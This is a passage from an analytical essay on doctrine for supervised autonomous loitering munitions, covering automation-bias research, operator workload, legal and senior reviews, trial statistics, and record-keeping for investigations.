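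A rule requiring a human to make the final decision would not have saved the airliner, because a human did make that decision. The operators of the 12 munitions could misread their screens in the same way, for instance by reading the distance between a bus and the target without noticing that it is shrinking. They are less likely to make this mistake if the display shows "bus approaching" than if they have to compare two successive distances.

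### What the experiments add

Researchers have also studied automation bias in experiments, where they know whether the machine's advice is right. The bias appears as two kinds of error. In an error of commission, people follow bad advice, such as a proposal to attack an excavator. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, for instance when the software does not flag a bus beside a tank.

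*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task alone, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer, which showed directly how the advice affected each person's judgement. The study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's stated competence also mattered.

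A short introductory course could therefore do harm by moving operators from mild distrust to unjustified confidence. The experiment can't establish this, because it compared different people rather than following the same people through a course. But the possibility is a good reason to test operators after training rather than count hours of instruction.

The cadet study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used the same design. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point completed the task, and the researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less likely both to accept bad advice and to reject good advice. The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People who apply and are admitted to a military academy may already differ from their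 peers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The laboratory task was also very different from combat. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% finished it, in a median time of 12 minutes and for a tiny amount of course credit. They were not tired or under fire, and they had not spent the previous three weeks watching the software succeed. These differences could distort the results in either direction. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, so combat might reduce automation bias. But the Patriot crews trusted their system even though the stakes were very high.

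Better software may not help with this. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the cadet study cites, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the munitions' error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, operators will see fewer mistakes and probably catch a smaller share of them. The total harm may still fall, but by less than the error rate.

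Staying vigilant is also difficult. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that it is unrealistic to expect people to watch closely for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and that people who have been out of the control loop are slower to detect a problem and act on it. The invented mission lasts only 30 minutes, which makes it easier to stay vigilant, but a crew may fly eight such missions in a day.

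### How many munitions one operator can supervise

The number of munitions one person can supervise depends on how often each needs attention and for how long, so no ratio will suit every weapon. Simple averages are also misleading. In the invented mission, proposals can lapse even though the two operators have time for 90 checks and receive only 60 proposals. Vehicles appear at uneven intervals, and an operator has to start her 40-second check within 20 seconds to finish before the proposal lapses.

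Suppose proposals reach an operator at random, once every *g* seconds on average, and she checks one at a time. She then starts a check every 40 + *g* × e^(−20/*g*) seconds on average. With six munitions each, the operators receive a proposal every 60 seconds, and the formula gives 83 seconds. Each therefore checks 60 ÷ 83, or 72%, of her proposals, and the rest lapse. The table gives the same calculation for other crews, each with 60 proposals per mission.

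| Operators | Munitions per operator | Proposals that lapse | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 15% | 28% |
| 2 | 6 | 28% | 48% |
| 1 | 12 | 46% | 72% |

With two operators, about 17 of the 60 proposals lapse, even though each operator spends less than half her time checking. A staff officer who looked only at workload might remove one operator, thinking the crew had time to spare.

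After a proposal lapses, the munition can propose the same vehicle again. But the operators may get tired of losing targets and shorten their checks. If they took 10 seconds instead of 40, almost no proposals would lapse and the unit's results would look much better, but the operators would be more likely to approve a strike on a civilian vehicle, such as a bus.

### Whether the operator is there to take the blame

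If operators rarely intervene, their main function may be to take the blame in an inquiry. The critical study *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the operator's role in the Patriot cases and in three airliner shootdowns: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. As its title suggests, a person can be formally in control of a weapon but contribute very little to the decision to use it.

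The two American cases partly support the charge. Time reported that the Vincennes findings blamed the crew and not the Aegis system. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not ending the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the officer and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that they knew they had engaged a jet.

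Formal punishment, however, was light. Central Command said it would take no disciplinary action over the F/A-18, and it found no negligence in the Tornado case. The letters accompanying Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) show that the Secretary of Defense wanted an administrative censure withdrawn. White's father said he did not hold the "young men responsible".

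So the operators were not simply scapegoats. A more serious version of the objection is that their presence lets everyone else assume the system is under human control. American air-defence systems had long been required to have "positive human control", a term Hawley says nobody clearly defined. Developers and commanders were confident they met the requirement, even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley traces the errors of 2003 to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Investigators who consider only whether the operator could have pressed stop will overlook those people.

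### Whether training, staffing and design can restore control

The usual reply is that operators fail because militaries prepare them badly, and that militaries can prepare them better. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines air-defence accidents and cases from Tesla, Boeing and Airbus, and concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and processes.

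The evidence that training helps is promising but thin. The cadet study is consistent with that claim, and Hawley mentions organisations that perform reliably under dangerous conditions, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers' deck crews. He adds that several of them had to build distinct subcultures that put them at odds with their parent institutions. The Army's experience with Patriot suggests how hard this is. Even after Patriot had killed three allied airmen, the Army mostly added new material to old courses and kept moving people out of key positions before they became truly proficient.

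Staffing is probably the weakest part of the reply, because militaries buy automation partly to reduce staff. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, an American targeting unit of 20 people using the Maven system matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 war. A force that cuts staff this way has little reason to add supervisors. Patriot units are also overstretched. In The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, an American general says that one battalion had been deployed in the Middle East for close to 500 days.

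Design can help if it gives operators more than an all-or-nothing choice. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The standby arrangement of 2003 was an attempt to add such a point, but it failed within days because the order to prepare had become an order to fire. New controls therefore need to be tried with crews who don't know what the trial will involve.

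The reply could still be right, since no military seems to have tried the full remedy on Patriot. But a doctrine cannot assume that a crew has real control just because it has the authority to stop an attack. Hawley himself concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. He still supports high automation where people cannot keep up, such as against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles.

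### Rules for the crew

For the 12 munitions, the doctrine should set a crew ratio for each mode based on the number of proposals. If more than, say, 20% of proposals lapse, the mission commander should take munitions out of the search or add an operator. She should not be able to accept shorter checks instead. A crew that loses contact with headquarters should stop attacking, because it may no longer know about friendly troops or a change in the weapons control status.

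Hawley's findings on vigilance do not give a watch length in minutes, so the force has to find a suitable one itself. Trainers can plant errors in simulated missions and see when operators begin to miss more of them. If crews caught 70% of planted errors in their first two missions of the day but only 50% in the third, the limit would be two missions. The trainers would need roughly 90 planted errors from each period to have a good chance of telling such a drop from luck, which is more than a single afternoon's exercise can provide.

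Operators also need practice in rejecting the machine's proposals. In training, a good share of those proposals should be wrong in ways the crew has not seen before, which is what the Defense Science Board meant by scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The console could also hide the machine's label until the operator has entered her own identification, as the survey experiments did. This would add a few seconds per vehicle and has not been shown to work in combat, but it would at least make her look at the vehicle first.

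Anyone who stops an attack in good faith needs protection. The cadet study cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. In Veto mode, this favours letting an attack proceed, because operators have to justify an act only if they stop it. If a 5% rate of needless stops is normal, a crew that handles 60 proposals per mission will make about three needless stops. Reviewers should study these stops but keep the results out of the operator's performance report. They should review approvals just as often, because a busy operator who has to explain only refusals will soon learn to approve.

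Finally, staff officers should watch the override rate, the share of the machine's proposals that operators refuse. If 5% of proposals are wrong and an attentive operator catches 70% of those, she will refuse about 3.5% of all proposals, or 7 in 200. The chance that she would refuse none in 200 is less than 0.1%, so if an operator does refuse none, either she is not really checking or the software is much better than the testers thought. Planting errors in the simulator can show which. Zero refusals in 20 proposals means very little, because an attentive operator would refuse none 49% of the time.

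The staff should not set a target for refusals, because operators would meet it by rejecting sound proposals. A very high refusal rate also needs investigation, since the software may have deteriorated or the crew may have stopped trusting the software. A crew that misses too many planted errors should lose access to Approve and Veto modes until it has retrained, though it could still use Select mode.

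## Testing, approving and revising the doctrine

A doctrine depends on assumptions that may be wrong. For the 12 munitions, the assumptions are that an operator can check a vehicle in 40 seconds, that a diving munition can still turn away at 200 metres, and that a superior usually answers within two minutes. Somebody has to test these assumptions before the weapon enters service, and again whenever the weapon or its surroundings change.

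### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews of its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

Lawyers reviewing a loitering munition are more likely to find that Veto mode would be unlawful near a village, or lawful only with recent pictures of the road, than to find the weapon unlawful everywhere. Restrictions like these belong in the doctrine as deployment limits, because a commander will never see them in a lawyer's file. The lawyers need the draft doctrine as well as the technical description, because the technical description doesn't cover when a commander may order Veto mode.

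France requires a legal review during preparation, production and operational use. According to the French Defense Ethics Committee, a weapon already in service needs a new review if innovations in "the weapon, means or doctrine" change its functions enough to call the earlier opinion into question. A change to the rules alone could therefore require a new review, even if the munition stayed the same. For example, the earlier opinion might no longer hold if a staff let Veto mode run for an hour instead of 10 minutes.

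### Testing the machine and the crew

Engineers check whether the software does what its specification requires. The Department of Defense wants testers to examine each of a weapon's operating states and how it can switch between them. The invented munitions have four modes and therefore 12 possible switches. The doctrine permits the six switches among Select, Approve and Veto if the right person authorizes them. The other six lead into or out of No-link, and none of them should happen in flight. Testers should try to cause them anyway, for example by cutting the link, restarting the software in mid-air or sending two contradictory orders at once.

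Crews then have to try the doctrine itself. Before fielding, American officials must verify that a weapon's doctrine, training and controls "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. The trial crew should be an ordinary one, not the manufacturer's staff, and should not know what is coming. A trial with simulated or inert munitions might include these events:

| What the trial director does | What should happen |
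|---|---|
| Drives a bus into view 3 seconds into a dive | The stop order reaches the munition within 21.7 seconds of the start of the dive |
| Cuts the link in Approve mode at 600 metres, then at 400 metres in another dive | The munition aborts the first dive and may finish the second |
| Has the superior refuse a request to move the box | The munitions stay in the old box, and nobody asks a second officer for a different answer |
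| Has the superior not answer | The request lapses after two minutes |
| Announces weapons hold by radio | The crew returns every munition to Select mode |
| Replaces an operator while munitions are in Veto mode | The new operator names the mode correctly before taking over |

Trials should include requests to attack that the superior refuses. Planners can easily leave these out, because an exercise in which an enemy column escapes looks like a failure. But a crew that has never been refused may treat the request as a formality and start planning the attack before the answer comes. The superior should also have other work to do during the trial. If he is just waiting by the radio, his quick answers are no guide to how long a real request will take.

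Jamming is harder to stage because it can disrupt other users of the radio spectrum, including aircraft. Testers may have to switch the link off in software instead. That tests what the munition does after it loses contact, but not whether it correctly treats a weak, intermittent signal as lost. At least some trials therefore need a real jammer.

### How many trials are enough

If testers show the munitions *n* civilian vehicles in independent trials and the true error rate is *p*, the chance that the munitions attack none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the munitions attack none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would produce this result less than one time in 20.

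Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To support the 0.5% error rate used in the earlier estimate of wrong attacks, the testers therefore need about 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 trials without a wrong attack. Twenty such trials would still be compatible with an error rate of 14%.

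If the munitions make one wrong attack, the testers need about 950 trials to support the same 0.5% limit, and with two they need about 1,260. They should fix the number of trials and permitted errors in advance, because if they can keep adding trials until the result looks good, the true confidence level falls below 95%. Even a weapon with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 600 trials without a mistake. A force in a hurry may therefore be tempted to dismiss a failed series as practice and start again.

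The trials also have to be independent. If 12 munitions with the same software each fly over the same 50 vehicles, the testers collect 600 observations but may learn little more than they would from 50 trials. With 50 trials, the bound is about 6%.

The mix of vehicles in the test also matters. If only 30 of 600 vehicles were excavators, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate for excavators is likely below about 10%. An error rate near 10% could be a serious problem on a road beside a building site.

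Field trials probably can't verify some requirements. In the earlier example of a box with 1 tank and 300 civilian vehicles, the error rate had to fall to 1 in 8,000 for 96% of attacks to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would take about 24,000 trials without an error. Until a force has such evidence, it should have operators approve each attack in places like that.

### Why an update or new ground can void the result

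The results of the 600 trials apply only to the software version, settings and conditions tested. An update that helps the munitions recognise tanks under camouflage nets may also make them mistake covered haystacks for tanks. Unfamiliar terrain can also raise the error rate. If the force wants to use the munitions on three kinds of terrain, by day and by night, and has no evidence that results from one combination apply to another, it needs six sets of 600 trials, or 3,600 in all.

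Testers can reduce the cost by replaying recorded flights through the new software. This is a good way to check whether the software still classifies the same vehicles correctly, provided the developers did not use those recordings to write the update. Replaying flights cannot show how a munition will behave when its own movements change what its camera sees.

After a weapon's initial operational testing, the Department of Defense requires tests to confirm that any further changes have not degraded critical safety features. Before fielding, it also requires proof that people can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements are in tension, because every quick correction creates software that nobody has tested as thoroughly as the original. A reasonable compromise would be to install an urgent correction after basic safety checks, but allow only Select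 mode until the testers have repeated the trials.

Some changes may come from outside the normal development process. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to let troops modify small drones in the field as necessary, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Replacing a broken bracket in the field is sensible, but fitting a different camera may change what the recognition software detects. The doctrine's annex should therefore list the parts that a unit may not replace without a new test.

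AI may also write some of the updates. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes general rules, in force since 8 September 2026, that require a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. Those records would help an investigator, but a reviewer cannot tell from the code how often the munitions will attack tractors.

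### The American senior review

The 2023 directive names the officials who must approve most autonomous weapons at each of two stages. An update was due but does not seem to have appeared.

| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgement; the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
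| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Trials have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action; doctrine and training are adequate; monitoring is in place; the legal review is complete |

A working group prepares the review. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the group's job was essentially to "put the paper package together" for the senior leaders who make the decision. All its members are federal employees or serving military personnel, so the directive gives outsiders no part in the review.

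The 12 munitions need both approvals because two of their modes, Veto and No-link, are autonomous, even if their crews nearly always use Approve. The manufacturer could avoid the review by removing those two modes, since semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. But if a later update restored either mode, the munitions would count as a modification of a non-autonomous weapon and would need both approvals.

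The directive also exempts the supervised defensive weapons described earlier and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Department guidance must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause does not cover testing or legal review, which are separate requirements, so a weapon that skips the senior review should still go through both. But an emergency that justifies a waiver will also put pressure on the testers.

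An approved weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier review. The word "substantially" is open to interpretation, and a dozen small updates could produce a very different weapon even if none is substantial on its own. Officials should therefore compare each new version with the one that senior leaders approved, rather than with the previous version.

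The review may also be too narrow. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If a program at another headquarters assigns targets to the 12 munitions, a review of the munitions alone would miss the software that makes the most important choices.

### The French approach

In guideline 13, the French Defense Ethics Committee proposes that the force validate a weapon's autonomous functions technically and operationally, before the weapon enters service and throughout its use. Operational validation includes doctrine, so a munition could pass every engineering test and still fail because its crew cannot apply the rules.

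Under Guideline 14, reports from operations go to other operational users and to technical and legal authorities. Legal authorities need them because the legal opinion on No-link mode may need to change if crews keep reporting that civilians appear after the last reconnaissance pictures are taken. Guideline 15 calls for methods of monitoring legality that suit automated decision-making.

Under Guideline 16, the analysis of risks and values begins when the military first specifies what it wants, and also covers off-the-shelf devices and software. If the military asks only for the fastest possible strike, developers may choose a dive speed of 120 metres per second, which leaves the operator about 6 seconds to intervene. It may be too late to change the speed by the time anyone drafts the doctrine.

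The American system makes it clearer who can stop a project, because it names the officials who must approve a weapon. The French guidelines are advice and name no such officials. But they have no general exemption for weapons that defend a base, and their legal review would cover some weapons that the American senior review does not. The committee wants a complete legal review whenever developers add decision-making autonomy to a lethal weapon, especially for identification, classification or opening fire. This review would probably cover a version of the munitions with only Select and Approve modes, because in Approve the software makes the first identification.

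Both countries expect weapons to be monitored after they enter service, which takes people and money long after approval. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on 10 Pentagon AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the officials did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. The projects included tools other than weapons, and some were at an early stage, so this does not prove that the department is breaking its directive. But the division that helps teach responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

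### Pressure for speed

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals of counter-drone systems. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The memorandum does not change the rules on operational use.

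The memorandum does not cover loitering munitions that hunt vehicles, but it shows what faster approval for them might look like. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Pentagon office building the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command is to develop a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

There is a good case for speed, because people can die when a defence arrives late, and a second safety review of the same jammer for the same use would do little to protect anyone. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that, as of May 2025, the Pentagon's policy office and the military services kept conflicting lists of the sites they could protect from drones. Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* cites the inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left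 critical bases exposed. Under Hegseth's principles, as ExecutiveGov summarises them, a purchase counts as a success only if operators have the training and permission to use the equipment lawfully and safely.

The 10 days begin only when the reviewers have what they need, so the limit is less alarming than it sounds. Ten days may be plenty for a familiar jammer with a full set of test results. For a new autonomous weapon, the danger is that reviewers will accept thin evidence so that the review can begin. A quick series of 60 trials without an error supports only the claim that the error rate is below 5%, which is ten times the rate assumed for the munitions. An interim approval on that basis could be reasonable for Select mode but not for Veto.

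When officials reuse earlier reviews, they may stretch the meaning of "same". The same jammer has very different consequences beside a civilian airport than at a remote base. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate agreement that federal agencies reached in November. For the munitions, a move from desert to farmland should never count as the same use.

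The memorandum also makes refusing harder than approving. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for an official who approves one. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a corrected copy dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". Operators in Veto mode face much the same incentive not to refuse. Requiring a short signed explanation for approvals as well would remove the imbalance and take little time.

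A Senate bill would give a proposed command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational tests. That would probably shorten the process, but the command's success would depend on fielding the weapons it tests. If Congress adopts this, an independent office should at least be able to see the raw results.

### What to record

The French Defense Ethics Committee warns that it can be hard to establish responsibility after an automated weapon destroys the wrong target. Investigators have to find out who decided to use the weapon in that environment, whether they knew about the possible error, and whether the deployment followed doctrine. A record of the button presses would not answer those questions. For the invented mission, the logs should include:

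- the software version and the value of every setting in the annex;
- the mode of each munition, with the time of every change and the person who ordered it;
- the employment framework and weapons control status, and every request to change them, including refused and unanswered ones;
- each proposal, approval, veto and stop order, with the times at which the console sent it and the munition received it, or the reverse for a proposal;
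- each munition's position, link status and sensor pictures;
- a recording of the operator's screen;
- what the approving officer knew about civilians, and how old that information was;
- what each strike hit, and who checked.

The screen recording matters because a munition's camera may have captured a bus that the display cropped out. Accurate clocks matter too. Suppose a munition hits a bus, and the console's log shows a stop order 21 seconds into the dive, which had to arrive by 21.7 seconds. If the clocks on the console and the munition differ by 2 seconds, the investigator cannot tell whether the operator was late or the munition failed to respond.

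The unit should send a copy of the logs to an office outside its chain of command as soon as the mission ends, in a form that reveals any alteration. A munition in No-link mode cannot send data back, so its orders and settings at launch may be the only evidence left.

### When to revise the doctrine

Some events should restrict the weapon immediately, while others can wait for the next revision. The thresholds below are invented.

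| Event | Immediate step | What the staff then reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong attack, or a stop order that arrived in time but failed | Suspend Veto and No-link; secure the logs | Whatever the investigation finds at fault |
| New software or a changed setting | Allow only Select, after safety checks | Error rates, time limits and the annex |
| New terrain, target type or enemy decoy | Stop use in those conditions | The field of employment, through requalification |
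| More than 20% of proposals lapse | Fly fewer munitions or add an operator | Crew ratios |
| Crews use Veto on more than a quarter of missions | None | Whether Approve is too slow, or commanders are misusing Veto |
| New law, policy or legal opinion | Suspend any mode that may now be unlawful | The limits and reserved powers it affects |
| A year without a revision | None | The whole doctrine |

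One wrong attack is enough to start an investigation but does not prove the testers' figure was wrong. At an error rate of 0.5%, ten missions on the quiet road would produce 1.8 wrong attacks on average if no operator intervened. If errors were independent, five or more would happen only about 4% of the time, so that many would be good evidence that something had changed.

Near misses are also worth reporting. If operators have stopped a weapon from diving on excavators six times, their unit may see nothing to report because no one has died. But a crew elsewhere may be about to use the same software beside a quarry, where it could make the same mistake.

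### Questions for an outsider

A journalist or legislator can ask whether a doctrine is sound without understanding the software. Secrecy affects some answers more than others.

| Question | Can an outsider get the answer? |
|---|---|
| What does the weapon do in each mode if nobody acts? | A force could publish this with little risk |
| Who may extend a mission, and what happens if that person does not answer? | The rule can be public, though not the names or codes |
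| How long do people have to stop an attack, and what happens if contact fails? | Only in general terms, because exact heights and delays would help an enemy use jammers |
| How many independent trials support the claimed error rate, and in what conditions? | Usually not, because detailed results would show an enemy where to hide |
| How did ordinary crews perform with jamming, wrong proposals and refused requests? | Usually not in detail |
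| Did officials exempt the weapon from senior review, or waive the review? | The American directive does not require them to publish this, although a yes or no would reveal little |
| What suspends an autonomous mode, and who decides? | A force could publish this, except for some thresholds |

An auditor with access to secret material can answer some of these questions for everyone else. The Government Accountability Office could report, without publishing how any weapon works, that three officials did not know about future monitoring. An auditor could also state whether a weapon had completed the required number of trials, or whether its crews had practised under jamming, without giving the figures an enemy would want.
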